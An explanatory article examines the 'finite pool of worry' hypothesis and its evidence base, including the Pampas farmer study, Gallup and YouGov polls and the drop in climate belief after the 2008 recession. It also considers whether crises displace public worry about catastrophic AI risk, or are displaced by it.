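# The finite pool of worry hypothesis and public concern about catastrophic AI risk

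## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, a person can worry only so much, so when worry about one threat grows, worry about other threats shrinks. The idea comes from the psychology of risk perception. Researchers have used it mostly to explain why public concern about the environment falls in hard times. Nothing in it is specific to the environment, so it applies just as well to catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

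Suppose a parent has been lying awake over a leaking roof. Then one of the children falls seriously ill, and for a month the parent hardly thinks about the roof, though it leaks as much as before. If the hypothesis is right, the illness has used up worry that used to go to the roof. The roof has to stay the same in this example, because a repair would be enough to explain why the parent stopped worrying about it. Displacement therefore requires the rise in one worry to cause the fall in the other, not just to coincide with it.

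### From bad days to farm risks

Later authors cite 1991 work by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, which was not about risk, as the source of the finite pool. Linville and Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two emotional events happen on the same day or on different days. People mostly wanted to keep bad events apart. Linville and Fischer proposed that everyone has limited resources for coping with emotional events, and that these resources recover with time. The two ideas are clearly similar, but the finite pool does not follow directly from this work. Coping with a bad event that has happened is different from worrying about one that might, and resources that recover after a day or two are not obviously a pool of fixed size.

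The hypothesis comes mainly from Elke Weber, a psychologist who did much of this work at Columbia University. Her book chapter *Perception and expectation of climate change* (1998, though later papers often date it to 1997) treats farmers' perceptions and judgments as a major influence on how climate change will affect agriculture. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, credit this chapter with the original version of the hypothesis, as an explanation of why environmental concern fluctuates.

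The research behind the chapter covered 48 farmers in east-central Illinois, about half of whom did not believe in global warming. Weber (2010) reports in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* that the farmers' memories of temperature and rainfall over the seven preceding growing seasons were skewed toward their beliefs. Those who thought the climate was changing remembered a trend, those who thought it stable remembered none, and the two groups made about equally large errors. Farmers who were concerned about warming also tended to take one protective step, such as irrigating, locking in a crop price on the futures market, or lobbying for government help, but hardly any took two. Weber named this the single-action bias and suggested that the first step relieves the worry, which removes the motive for a second.

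That finding is about worry and is related to the finite pool hypothesis, but it is not evidence that one worry displaces another. To detect displacement, a researcher has to track worry about at least two threats, and data on memory, belief and protective action can't substitute for that.

### Fourteen farmers in the Pampas

Hansen, Marx and Weber tested the hypothesis directly in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004), working with members of a farmers' association in the Pampas, Argentina's grain belt. In September 2002, 14 farmers each received maps and descriptions of two pieces of land, divided into six lots apiece, and decided what to plant on every lot. They also rated how much each of four kinds of risk worried them, from 0 ("not at all worried") to 10 ("extremely worried"). They then received a seasonal forecast of La Niña,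 a cooling of the tropical Pacific that tends to bring the Pampas a dry spring, and repeated the exercise with nothing else changed. Both rounds used Argentina's actual political situation, which gave people much to worry about, as the government had defaulted on its debt less than a year earlier.

| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (taxes and so on) | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 |
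| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 |
| Prices of seed, fertilizer and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 |
| Sum of the four | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 |

Worry about the climate went up and worry about politics went down, as the hypothesis predicts. Hansen and colleagues rightly claimed only "some evidence" for it, because the fall in political worry was half a point and significant only at the 10% level, where most psychologists ask for 5%. The largest change in the data runs against the hypothesis. Worry about input prices rose by more than three times as much as political worry fell, although the forecast had not mentioned them. A farmer might sensibly reason that a seed bill hurts more in a year of poor harvests, but that would still be generalization, in which fear of one threat raises concern about others, the opposite of displacement.

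Adding up the four ratings is crude, because points on a questionnaire are not units of worry and the farmers surely had other worries that nobody asked about. Less worry about those things could have offset the extra 2.4 points, so the four ratings cannot show whether the pool is finite.

The design suits the question because the same people rated several worries twice, and the experimenters deliberately raised one of them. But it had no control group of farmers who repeated the exercise without a forecast. Every farmer went through the rounds in the same order, and political worry started so near the top of the scale that it had more room to fall than to rise. It would not be surprising if ratings drifted by half a point when people answered the same questionnaire again, and with only 14 people it would be very hard to distinguish that drift from one worry displacing another.

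As a second piece of evidence, Hansen and colleagues reported that within each round, the farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which in a group of 14 requires a correlation of about 0.53 in either direction. Even a much stronger correlation would show only that different farmers worry about different things. A farmer whose land floods every few years and one with a large tax bill will differ in this way whether or not either has a limited capacity for worry.

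Later accounts have simplified the result. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the paper that brought the phrase to climate researchers, lists all four worries but reports only that climate worry rose and political worry fell. Weber repeated this account in 2010. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, say the study linked concern about climate change with lower political concern, although the farmers rated the weather risk to one season's crops. Later accounts also tend to lose the direction of the effect. Evensen and colleagues describe the hypothesis as saying that environmental and climate concerns diminish as other worries grow, whereas in the Pampas study worry about climate grew and worry about politics fell.

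In 2006 Weber added a second example, writing that American concern about terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, seemed to have lowered concern about the environment and civil liberties. By 2010 the claim no longer included the word "seem", and it covered climate change as well. This is an observation about national opinion, and there is no way to rule out other explanations, because many other things changed in those years.

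### Why worry might run short

The best-supported part of the proposed mechanism is that worry drives action. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argued that when people's immediate feelings about a risk, such as fear and dread, conflict with their estimates of how likely and how bad it is, the feelings often govern their behavior. This contradicts the standard view in economics, that people respond to a risk by weighing its likelihood and severity. Many people fear plane crashes, which they know are unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are more likely. Someone who understands a danger but does not feel worried by it will probably do nothing about it.

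Unlike estimates of risk, feelings also respond to how near and vivid a danger is, even when its likelihood and severity stay the same. In Weber's account, people picture a hurricane due tomorrow concretely and with emotion, while coastal flooding 30 or 50 years away remains an abstraction. Reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports of the same illness under its scientific name. Personal experience also affects worry more than statistics do, and in 2006 few people in rich countries had experienced anything they could blame on global warming. On this account, a near, vivid threat will draw more worry than a distant, abstract one whenever the two compete.

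Vividness can explain why people worry more about a war than about the climate, but not why they worry less about the climate once the war begins. To explain that drop, the hypothesis needs a limit on worry, and the argument for one relies on the idea that worry is hard to sustain. Taylor (1991), in *Asymmetrical Effects of Positive and Negative Events*, described a pattern that makes this idea plausible. A bad event sets off strong, rapid responses in body and mind, and other responses then damp these down. This pattern accounts for a worry that fades by itself, but it does not show that one worry fades because another has arrived.

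Another candidate for the limited resource is attention. Loewenstein and colleagues discuss the view that fast emotional reactions exist to interrupt whatever a person is thinking about and direct attention to imminent danger. A person occupied with one alarm has less attention for a second. In 2010 Weber likewise described attention as a very scarce resource that people cannot save or borrow as they can money. If attention is what is limited, though, the hypothesis is no longer about worry, because a person can stop thinking about a threat without becoming any less worried when someone brings it up.

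### Worry, attention and priority

Worry is repeated, unpleasant thought about a possible harm. Surveys usually ask people how worried or concerned they are rather than measure these thoughts directly. Attention is how much people notice a threat, look up information about it, discuss it or report on it, whether or not it worries them. Priority is where a person ranks a problem against others, as when a pollster asks them to name the most important problem facing the country.

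The parent with the leaking roof shows that attention and priority can fall while worry does not. During the child's illness, the parent gives the roof no attention. If a pollster asked for the family's most important problem, the parent would name the child's illness, so the roof has lost priority too. But if the pollster asked, "How worried are you about your roof?", the parent might still answer "very". Only a drop in that reported worry would support the hypothesis as its name describes it. A fall in priority is especially weak evidence, because only one problem can rank first, and a new one at the top pushes the rest down even if a person's capacity for worry is unlimited.

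Researchers have not always distinguished the three. Weber extended the hypothesis to the drop in American climate concern after the 2008 financial crisis, but the poll had asked how serious a problem climate change was, which people can judge without feeling worried. Researchers have since drawn the distinctions more carefully. Błaszczyk and Dyczek credit a team led by Matthew Sisco with separating a finite pool of attention from a finite pool of worry. Evensen and colleagues found that in Britain in 2020 the share of tweets about the climate fell by more than half, while people surveyed both before and during the pandemic rated climate change about as serious both times.

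### Two ways of applying it to AI

None of the founding studies examined AI, so any application of the hypothesis to AI is an extension by analogy. There are two such extensions.

In one application of the hypothesis to AI, a recession, war or pandemic makes people worry about rent or safety, and they worry less about what advanced AI might do even though the risk from AI has not fallen. AI would then be in the position climate change was in during 2008. This can only happen to people who were already worried about AI.

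In the other, worry about AI catastrophe crowds out other worries. Weber gave climate scientists a similar warning. If they succeed in frightening the public about warming, they may lower its concern about other risks, so they should consider the whole portfolio of risks they want people to keep in mind. Applied to AI, this warning is close to the distraction argument, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from harms AI already causes. The finite pool would explain such a shift only if the talk made people more worried about catastrophe and that added worry then reduced their worry about existing harms.

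The psychology doesn't make clear whether worry about AI would displace other worries or be displaced by them. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and most people can picture one only dimly, so worries about unemployment or illness should easily displace it. But Weber reports that dread and novelty do most to make a hazard frightening. Dread comes from catastrophic consequences and a lack of control, and a hazard is novel when its effects are untested by time. Nuclear accidents score high on dread, genetic technology scores high on novelty, and a catastrophe caused by AI seems to have both. The two applications of the hypothesis are also hard to reconcile. If worry about AI is so abstract that any ordinary crisis can displace it, it is unlikely to displace worry about a lost job. Anyone who holds both views has to explain why the same fear is weak in one case and strong in the other.

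## What "finite" could mean and what each meaning predicts

Whether a new crisis should make people worry less about AI depends on what "finite" means, and researchers have mostly left that open. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, for example, describes the hypothesis as the view that humans have finite emotional resources. That could mean at least three things.

The most literal meaning of "finite" is a fixed total. Each person has a set amount of worry and always uses all of it. If a war breaks out and someone starts to worry about it, their worry about other things, such as AI, the climate or the rent, must fall by the same amount. This applies equally to calm and anxious people. If engineers made advanced AI completely safe, people who had worried about it would soon worry more about other things, and their total worry would stay the same. Few psychologists would probably defend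 this version once it was spelled out, but it is the easiest to test because it is the only one that predicts displacement in everyone.

A weaker reading of "finite" is that worry has a ceiling. A person's total worry can rise and fall below it, and one worry pushes out another only when the total is close to it. Someone with few other worries can start worrying about the war and stay just as worried about AI, but someone already very worried about a job, a parent and the climate cannot. On average, a crisis would displace little worry in good times and more in bad ones.

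Nobody has said where the ceiling on worry is, so when a study finds no displacement, a defender can always reply that people had not reached it. A better test would measure people's total worry before a crisis and check whether displacement is larger among the most worried. Even this test could mislead, because ratings near the top of the scale, like the Pampas farmers' worry about politics, tend to fall when measured again whether or not worry has a ceiling.

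The limit might instead be on time. Someone who spends the evening reading about the war is not spending it thinking about AI. That person worries about AI less often but, like the parent with the leaking roof, might still answer "very" when a pollster asks. If so, thoughts about AI should also come back once the war is out of the news. Total worry may rise, because people can take time for it from work, sleep or television.

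| What is limited | Total worry after a new crisis | Worry about AI in a calm person | Worry about AI in a very worried person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | Stays the same | Falls | Falls |
| Ceiling | Rises until it reaches the limit | Stays the same | Falls |
| Time | Can rise | Less frequent thoughts, perhaps the same rating | Less frequent thoughts, perhaps the same rating |

### The arithmetic of a fixed total

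Suppose a person rates *n* worries on many occasions, and the ratings always add up to the same number. Variance measures how much a quantity moves around its average, so a total that never moves has a variance of zero. The variance of any total equals the variances of its parts plus the covariances between them, and there are *n*(*n* − 1) of those, counting each pair in both directions. If every worry has the same variance *v*, and the average correlation between two worries is *r*, then:

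*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv* = 0

*r* = −1/(*n* − 1)

If total worry is fixed, the correlation between two worries is −1, because one must fall by exactly as much as the other rises. With three worries the average correlation between pairs is −0.5, and with nine it is −0.125, because a rise in one is offset by smaller falls spread across the others. Psychologists know this result from personality tests in which everyone's scores must add up to the same total. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* lists it among the drawbacks of such tests.

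Only the average correlation has to be negative. Two of the nine worries could rise and fall together for years, as worries about the economy and unemployment do, and the total could still be fixed if the correlations between other pairs were negative enough to offset this. So a study of two worries cannot refute the fixed total, whichever way they move. But −1/(*n* − 1) is the lowest average correlation that *n* equally variable worries can have, since a variance cannot be less than zero. The fixed total therefore predicts the most displacement mathematically possible, and real data could show substantial displacement and still fall short of it.

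A bigger difficulty is that no questionnaire lists every worry. If a person has 30 worries and a rise in one is offset equally by the other 29, the average correlation between worries is only about −0.03, and a researcher who measured nine of them would find almost no correlation. That result is consistent with a fixed total. A fixed total is much harder to defend if most of the listed worries rise together, because its defender then has to find unlisted worries that fell by just as much.

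### Why comparing people cannot settle it

All of this concerns one person over time. The correlations that researchers usually publish compare different people at one moment, and those can come out positive even if every person has a fixed total. Take two people who rate three worries before and after an economic crisis:

| | AI | Climate | Economy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy worrier, before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
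| Heavy worrier, after | 7 | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| Light worrier, before | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Light worrier, after | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The economic crisis makes both people worry less about AI, while each person's total worry stays the same, as a fixed total predicts. But a pollster who surveys them after the crisis finds that the person more worried about the economy (16 against 6) is also more worried about AI (7 against 3). The pollster might well conclude that the two worries go together, and across people they do, because some people worry more than others about everything.

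In real surveys, as in the pollster's, people who worry more about one thing tend to worry more about others. Among 517 young people in Britain, *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions* found positive correlations between all the worries it covered, including 0.27 between climate change and the economy. *Worry About COVID-19 and Other Extreme Events Amongst Educators in Australia* found correlations of 0.30 to 0.52 between worries about pandemics, natural disasters and incidents such as a death by suicide. In *The Relation between Self-Reported Worry and Annoyance from Air and Road Traffic*, people rated thirteen sources of worry, and all 78 pairs correlated positively, nearly all at 0.45 or more.

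If the questionnaires covered most of what people worry about, these results rule out a pool of the same size in everybody. They don't refute the finite pool hypothesis itself, because we would expect the same results if pools differ in size, or if some people tick higher numbers than others. For the same reason, the negative correlations among the Pampas farmers do not support the hypothesis.

A German study shows how much correlations across people can differ from correlations within people. In *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety*, Kühner and Zacher (2026) questioned 1,152 adults up to four times over nine months about climate worry and climate anxiety, meaning distress strong enough to disrupt concentration or work. The two correlated at 0.44 across people, but at only 0.11 within people, when each person's answers were compared with that person's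 own average. So even for two feelings about the same threat, knowing that more anxious people tend to worry more doesn't tell us much about whether the two rise together within a person.

### What each kind of study can show

A panel survey can record the heavy worrier's drop from 10 to 7, and so detect displacement that a single survey would miss. It can also check whether the people whose worry about the crisis rose most are the ones whose worry about AI fell most. But it cannot rule out other causes of the fall in worry about AI, such as a government announcing new AI regulations in the month the crisis begins.

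Panel studies also depend on people's worry changing over time. In the study by Kühner and Zacher, only 13% of the variation in climate worry came from changes within people, and the rest came from stable differences between them. Worry changes more over longer periods. *Worries across time and age in the German Socio-Economic Panel study* (Rohrer, Brümmer and colleagues, 2021) found that most types of worry increased with age, apart from the effects of particular events. This is hard to reconcile with a total fixed for life, though the total could still be fixed from one month to the next.

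A repeated cross-section surveys different people each time, so it can't show whose worries changed. If average worry about AI falls while average worry about the economy rises, the people who stopped worrying about AI may not be the ones who started worrying about the economy. But this design can still refute the claim that each person's total worry is fixed, because the average total would then have to stay the same too, as long as the survey covers most worries and the population hasn't changed much. Breaking the results down by group also helps, because displacement should be largest in the groups that the new crisis worried most.

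Experiments provide the best evidence of cause. If researchers randomly assign half the participants to read about a looming recession, and that half then reports less worry about AI than the other half, the reading almost certainly caused the difference. But reading an article in a survey is a much smaller event than a recession. An effect measured ten minutes later may only mean that the recession is on people's minds, and an experiment that finds no effect may have raised worry too little to reach a ceiling.

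### Rankings and ratings

No study design can show whether worry is finite if the question forces worries to compete. When people rank problems, one can rise only if another falls. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans naming COVID-19 as the country's most important problem rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April, which left less room for every other answer. When people rate each problem separately, they can call all of them very worrying, or none.

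Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, showed that requiring scores to add up to a fixed total can make their correlations negative even when nothing has displaced anything else. Clemans used six test scores for each of 129 students at the University of Washington. Students good at one subject tended to be good at others, so 14 of the 15 pairs of scores correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.34. Clemans then calculated what the correlations would be for the same students if each student's scores had to add up to the same total. Eleven of the 15 turned negative. The correlation between vocabulary and mathematics went from 0.34 to −0.44, and the average fell to −0.20, which equals −1/(*n* − 1) for six scores.

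In a made-up example by Clemans, ten students all had the same score on one measure, but once their totals were made equal, that measure varied more than any other. Similarly, a person's worry about AI could stay constant through a pandemic and a war and still look unstable to anyone who tracked only its rank or its share of the person's total worry.

Rankings also don't show how much people worry. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon, whose test measured the relative strength of six values, warned in a passage Clemans quotes that an apathetic person's highest value may be weaker than a passionate person's lowest. In the example above, the two people would give the same ranking after the crisis, even though the light worrier's greatest worry, the economy, is at 6 and the heavy worrier's smallest worries, AI and the climate, are at 7 each.

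Ratings of different problems sometimes rise together. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, compares surveys from February 2025 and April 2026. The share of Americans calling unemployment a very big problem rose by 11 points, the budget deficit by 7, health care costs by 6 and inflation by 3. The share for illegal immigration fell by 10 points, much less than the four rises combined. However, people can call something a big problem for the country without worrying about it, and AI was not on the list.

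### Gallup's list of worries

The longest-running test of whether total worry is fixed comes from Gallup (2025). Nearly every March since 2001, Gallup has read about 1,000 American adults a list of national problems and asked whether they personally worry about each a great deal, a fair amount, only a little or not at all. Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* (2026) reports that the share answering "a great deal," averaged across the problems, was 38% in 2020 (the lowest on record), 46% in 2025 and 43% in 2026. The growth of the list from 13 problems in 2020 to 16 in 2025 does not explain the rise between those years, because the original 13 also averaged 46% in 2025.

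The fixed total looks nearly right for one period, 2007 to 2010. As the financial crisis hit, the share worrying a great deal about the economy rose from 39% to 70%, and about unemployment from 25% to 59%, a combined rise of 65 points. The other ten problems on the list lost 45 points between them, and the average for all twelve hardly moved, from 41.9% to 43.6%. Gallup (2017) similarly suggested that Americans may worry more about hunger and homelessness when other issues, such as the economy in 2010 and 2011, are not dominating national attention.

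Data from a longer period fit the idea less well. Gallup asked about those same twelve problems in 19 surveys from 2005 to 2025. If the total were fixed, their average would stay constant. If the twelve worries moved independently of one another, the average would have a standard deviation (its typical distance from its long-run mean) of about 2.1 points. The actual standard deviation is 2.0. Sampling error accounts for part of this movement, but it can hardly explain the change from 2005 to 2006, when eleven of the twelve worries rose and the average went from 38.5% to 43.9%.

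The record low of 2020 comes from interviews Gallup conducted from March 2 to 13, as the pandemic reached the United States. COVID-19 was not on the list of problems. Compared with 2019, worry fell for 12 of the 13 problems and stayed level for the economy, as we would expect if COVID-19 was drawing worry away from other problems.

Differences between the parties make that explanation doubtful. Gallup (2020) asked a separate question on the same interview dates and found that 60% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that they or a family member would be exposed to the virus, up from 36% in February. The rise was 47 points among Democrats, 20 among independents and 12 among Republicans. If worry about the virus displaced other worries, Democrats' other worries should have fallen most. But Gallup reports that Democrats' average worry about the listed problems stayed between 47% and 49%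 throughout Donald Trump's first term, while the average for Republicans, whose worry about the virus had risen least, reached a low in 2020.

The 2021 survey is also hard to reconcile with a fixed total. After a year of the pandemic, Gallup (2021) found large increases in worry about race relations (17 points), the economy (16), energy (15) and hunger and homelessness (8). Worry about the 13 problems averaged 45.4%, compared with 42.3% in 2019. If the total were fixed, the average could only have returned to its 2019 level, even if Americans had completely stopped worrying about COVID-19 by then. Some of these increases had their own causes, such as the murder of George Floyd and the failure of the Texas power grid, but under a fixed total each increase should have reduced other worries.

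The party in power seems to matter more than any limit on worry. Gallup's *Worry About U.S. Economy, Healthcare, Social Security Surges* (2025) reports that people generally worry more about the country's problems when the other party holds the White House. By Gallup's figures, Republicans' average worry fell from 53% in Joe Biden's last year as president to 42% soon after Trump returned and 30% a year later, while Democrats' average went from 37% to 52% and then 51%. The 2026 survey took place during a war with Iran, which was not on the list, and the war may have displaced a little worry. But it cannot explain why about half of the Republican decline had already happened by March 2025, or why Democrats' worry barely changed between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. For total worry to have stayed fixed, Republicans would have had to move almost half of their worry to unlisted problems just as their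 own party took over.

All of these comparisons depend on what the list leaves out. Another Gallup question avoids this problem by asking whether people worried a lot the day before, about anything. The answers normally change little, but Gallup (2020) found that the share who had worried a lot rose by 21 points, to 59%, between the summer of 2019 and early April 2020. It rose by 5 points during 2008. The question does not measure how much each person worried, but if everyone's capacity for worry were always fully used, a pandemic should not have added about 53 million Americans to the count. Gallup reported that the share had fallen to 47% by late April and early May, although the pandemic was far from over. The total can therefore rise and fall quickly, which rules out a fixed total about as clearly as a survey can, but does not rule out a ceiling that most people had not reached.

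### Nine ways for humanity to end

None of Gallup's lists included AI. The pollster YouGov did include it in April 2023, when it asked 1,000 American adult citizens how concerned they were that each of nine threats would end the human race. The shares at least somewhat concerned were:

| Threat | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
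| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

These add up to an average of about 4.2 threats per person, but one in ten people were concerned about all nine and 17% about none. If everyone had the same amount of concern for such threats, most people would have been concerned about roughly four. If people had answered each question independently, fewer than one in a thousand would have been concerned about all nine and about three in a thousand about none. So people who were concerned about one threat to humanity tended to be concerned about others.

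This is another comparison between people, so it does not rule out a pool whose size varies from person to person. It is even weaker evidence about total worry, because the 17% may have been worried about other things, such as their rent. Some of them may also have thought human extinction was impossible. At least for AI, YouGov asked about concern only among people who had not already said that outcome was impossible, and 10% had said so.

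The poll also shows how ratings differ from rankings. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about AI without the other eight threats, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned, the same share as in the longer poll. The rating was no lower when the survey also asked about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, though AI ranked fifth. But the question order also differed. The first poll asked about pausing AI development, mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", before it asked about extinction, while the longer poll asked about the pause afterwards. Reading about those fears may have raised concern in the first poll, so the match could be partly luck.

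If worry has a ceiling, the people concerned about all nine threats should be among the closest to it, and a new crisis should lower their concern about AI more than it lowers other people's. Testing this would require interviewing the same people again after a crisis began. It would also require a finer scale, since someone who went from "very" to "somewhat" concerned about AI would still count toward the 46%.

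## The fall in climate concern after the 2008 financial crisis

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from the United States in 2008 and 2009, when belief in global warming dropped as unemployment climbed. The recession had begun in December 2007 and became much worse after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) reported that the share of Americans who said there was solid evidence the earth was getting warmer fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in early October 2009. The share calling global warming a very serious problem fell from 44% to 35% over the same period.

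Neither question measured worry, so anyone who interprets the results as displaced worry has to explain why fear of losing a job would make someone doubt that the planet is warming. They also have to show that the recession caused the fall, because many other things happened in those 18 months.

### How far belief fell

| | Solid evidence of warming, April 2008 | October 2009 | Very serious problem, April 2008 | October 2009 |
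|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% | 57% | 44% | 35% |
| Democrats | 83% | 75% | 57% | 49% |
| Independents | 75% | 53% | 46% | 33% |
| Republicans | 49% | 35% | 22% | 14% |

Pew Research Center's figures suggest that Americans saw warming as less serious mainly because fewer of them believed in it. In October 2009, 97% of people who blamed warming mostly on human activity said it was a problem. Of those who blamed natural patterns, 65% called it at least somewhat serious, as did about a third of those who saw no solid evidence of warming. Pew found these proportions largely unchanged since April 2008, but the groups had changed in size. Pew's *Global Warming* (2009) reports that the share of Americans blaming human activity fell from 47% to 36%, while the share seeing no solid evidence rose from 21% to a third. Those shifts alone would lower the share calling warming at least somewhat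 serious by about 8 points, which matches the actual fall from 73% to 65%.

This does not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis well. The parent with the sick child stopped thinking about the leaking roof but still believed it leaked. If the recession had used up Americans' worry in the same way, people who still blamed human activity for warming should have become less likely to call it a problem, but apparently they did not. Some of them may have moved from "very" to "somewhat" serious, which these proportions would not show. Repeated cross-sectional surveys like Pew's also cannot show who changed their minds.

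Other polls gave different estimates of the fall. Jon Krosnick of Stanford University, whose own surveys had put belief in warming at around 80% since 1997, called Pew's result "implausible", according to the Washington Examiner's *Poll: Americans' belief in global warming cools*. But Ipsos (2012) reported that the share of Americans who believed the earth had been gradually warming over the past century fell by about 10 points between 2007 and 2009, though large majorities still believed it. Belief therefore does seem to have fallen, but Pew's wording may have exaggerated the drop, since a question about "solid evidence" invites people to judge the science as well as the temperature.

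Concern also stayed low for years. *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* (Aton, 2020) reports that nearly half of Americans in Gallup's 2010 poll thought global warming had been exaggerated, 15 points more than in 2007, and that opinion did not recover until 2016. Unemployment recovered about as slowly, which fits the economic explanation, but two slow recoveries over the same years are weak evidence that one caused the other.

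The British evidence is weaker than later citations suggest. Whitmarsh (2011), in *Scepticism and uncertainty about climate change*, compared postal surveys of the British public from 2003 and 2008. Uncertainty about climate change had barely changed, but the share of respondents who thought people were exaggerating it had doubled. Later authors, including Evensen and colleagues, cite this increase as an effect of the recession. However, the surveys were five years apart and the British economy was growing for most of that time, so much of the increase could have come before the crisis. Whitmarsh offered the finite pool of worry as one of several interpretations, along with people's tendency to favor evidence that supports what they already think.

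*Uncertain Climate* (Poortinga, Spence and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2009 poll for the European Commission, which found that 27% of people across Europe thought the seriousness of climate change had been exaggerated, compared with 40% in Britain. The paper also describes doubt as growing on both sides of the Atlantic. The recession reached nearly all of Europe, so it alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between Britain and its neighbors.

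### Blaming unemployment

In 2012, Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal concluded from more than thirty years of opinion data that economic insecurity was the most likely cause of the fall in belief. They argued that party politics, media coverage and the weather could not explain why belief fell so suddenly or when it did. In *Social Welfare Generosity and Public Opinion about Climate Change* (2013), Scruggs called the environment a "fair weather friend" but acknowledged that researchers did not understand well why beliefs about the facts should change with the economy.

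A national average cannot separate unemployment from everything else that happened at the same time. Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, therefore compared places where unemployment rose by different amounts. They had data on internet searches, beliefs and priorities:

| Data | What it measures | Change for each one-point rise in unemployment | After allowing for changes common to all places |
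|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches for "global warming" by state, 2004 to 2010 | Attention | −0.05 standard deviations | Already allowed for, and statistically significant |
| National surveys, October 2008 and the turn of 2010 | Belief that global warming is happening | −3.4 percentage points | Negative, but not significant |
| California surveys, January 2008 to May 2009 | Priority (environment named as the state's most important issue) | −0.4 percentage points | Not significant |

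The last column matters most. If a national event lowered belief by 14 points everywhere while unemployment was rising everywhere, a researcher who ignored the event would attribute the whole fall to unemployment. Something like this may have happened in the national survey. Average unemployment in the respondents' states rose from 6.3% to 9.9%, so the estimate of 3.4 points of belief per point of unemployment implies that the economy caused a fall of about 12 points, almost as large as the entire drop in Pew's polls. When Kahn and Kotchen allowed for the average difference between the two surveys, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

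They attribute this to a lack of variation, since unemployment rose in most states at once. That is reasonable, and an effect that isn't significant may still exist. But it means their results on belief only compare belief before and after unemployment rose.

The search data are stronger evidence. In months when a state's unemployment rose more than other states' did, its residents searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". The two changes were about the same size, which Kahn and Kotchen considered at least consistent with one concern crowding out the other. However, they measured each change relative to how much searches for that term usually varied, so equal changes need not mean equal numbers of searches. Some people who searched for "unemployment" were also presumably trying to claim benefits.

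State politics complicates the result further. Searches for "global warming" fell more in states that had voted more heavily for the Democrat John Kerry in 2004, although searches for "unemployment" rose less there. The estimates imply that in states where Kerry had won less than about 41% of the vote, higher unemployment went with slightly more searches for global warming. If fear of unemployment were reducing interest in the climate, we would expect climate searches to fall most where unemployment searches rose most. Kahn and Kotchen suggest that Republicans had less climate concern to lose, which would reconcile these results with the hypothesis, but this explanation is post hoc.

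In California, a rise of about three percentage points in a county's unemployment rate halved the predicted share of people naming the environment as the state's most important issue, from 1.4% to 0.7%. The shares naming immigration, education and health also fell, while more people named the economy and jobs. Because each person could name only one issue, these declines are no evidence of a limit on worry.

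Benegal's *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes towards anthropogenic climate change* came closer to measuring worry by looking at how much economic risk people felt they faced. In surveys from 2006 to 2014, people who felt more at risk, and people in areas with higher unemployment, were more likely to deny climate change. This was true of both Democrats and Republicans, so party loyalty does not fully explain the pattern. But people who feel economically insecure may differ from others in many ways, and may have doubted climate change before they felt insecure.

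### How worry could turn into doubt

Whitmarsh's explanation for why a shortage of worry would affect belief, quoted by Evensen and colleagues, is that displaced concern about the climate is "expressed through doubt about the reality or severity of the issue". This could happen in at least two ways, only one of which involves a finite pool of worry.

Worry about losing a job could displace worry about global warming, and the lack of worry could then lead to doubt. For example, a car worker in Michigan in 2009 whose plant was laying people off might have thought about little else and stopped feeling much about global warming. When a pollster called, the worker might have noticed this lack of alarm and concluded that the problem couldn't be so serious, or that the evidence couldn't be so solid.

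Suppose instead that the worker has heard that limits on carbon emissions will raise energy prices and close more plants. The worker then has a reason to hope that warming isn't real and starts to find the skeptics convincing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning toward a conclusion one wants to reach. It can happen even if worry has no limit, and it could happen to someone who had never worried about the climate.

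The finite pool of worry hypothesis and motivated reasoning both predict more doubt about climate change where more people lose their jobs. They differ on threats that could be prevented at no expense to workers. If worry is finite, layoffs should also reduce concern about an asteroid impact, for example. Motivated reasoning does not predict that drop, because workers have no financial reason to dismiss the threat. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations by asking only about climate change.

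Some of the evidence fits motivated reasoning. Whitmarsh found that people's political and environmental values predicted skepticism better than their education or knowledge did. In Pew Research Center's polls, belief in solid evidence of warming fell from 75% to 44% in the Mountain West, which has large coal mines, and from 69% to 49% around the Great Lakes, a center of heavy industry. Limits on emissions threatened both regions. But the Great Lakes states also had some of the country's highest unemployment, so displacement could explain the fall there too. The regional samples are also small, since each poll surveyed about 1,500 people nationwide.

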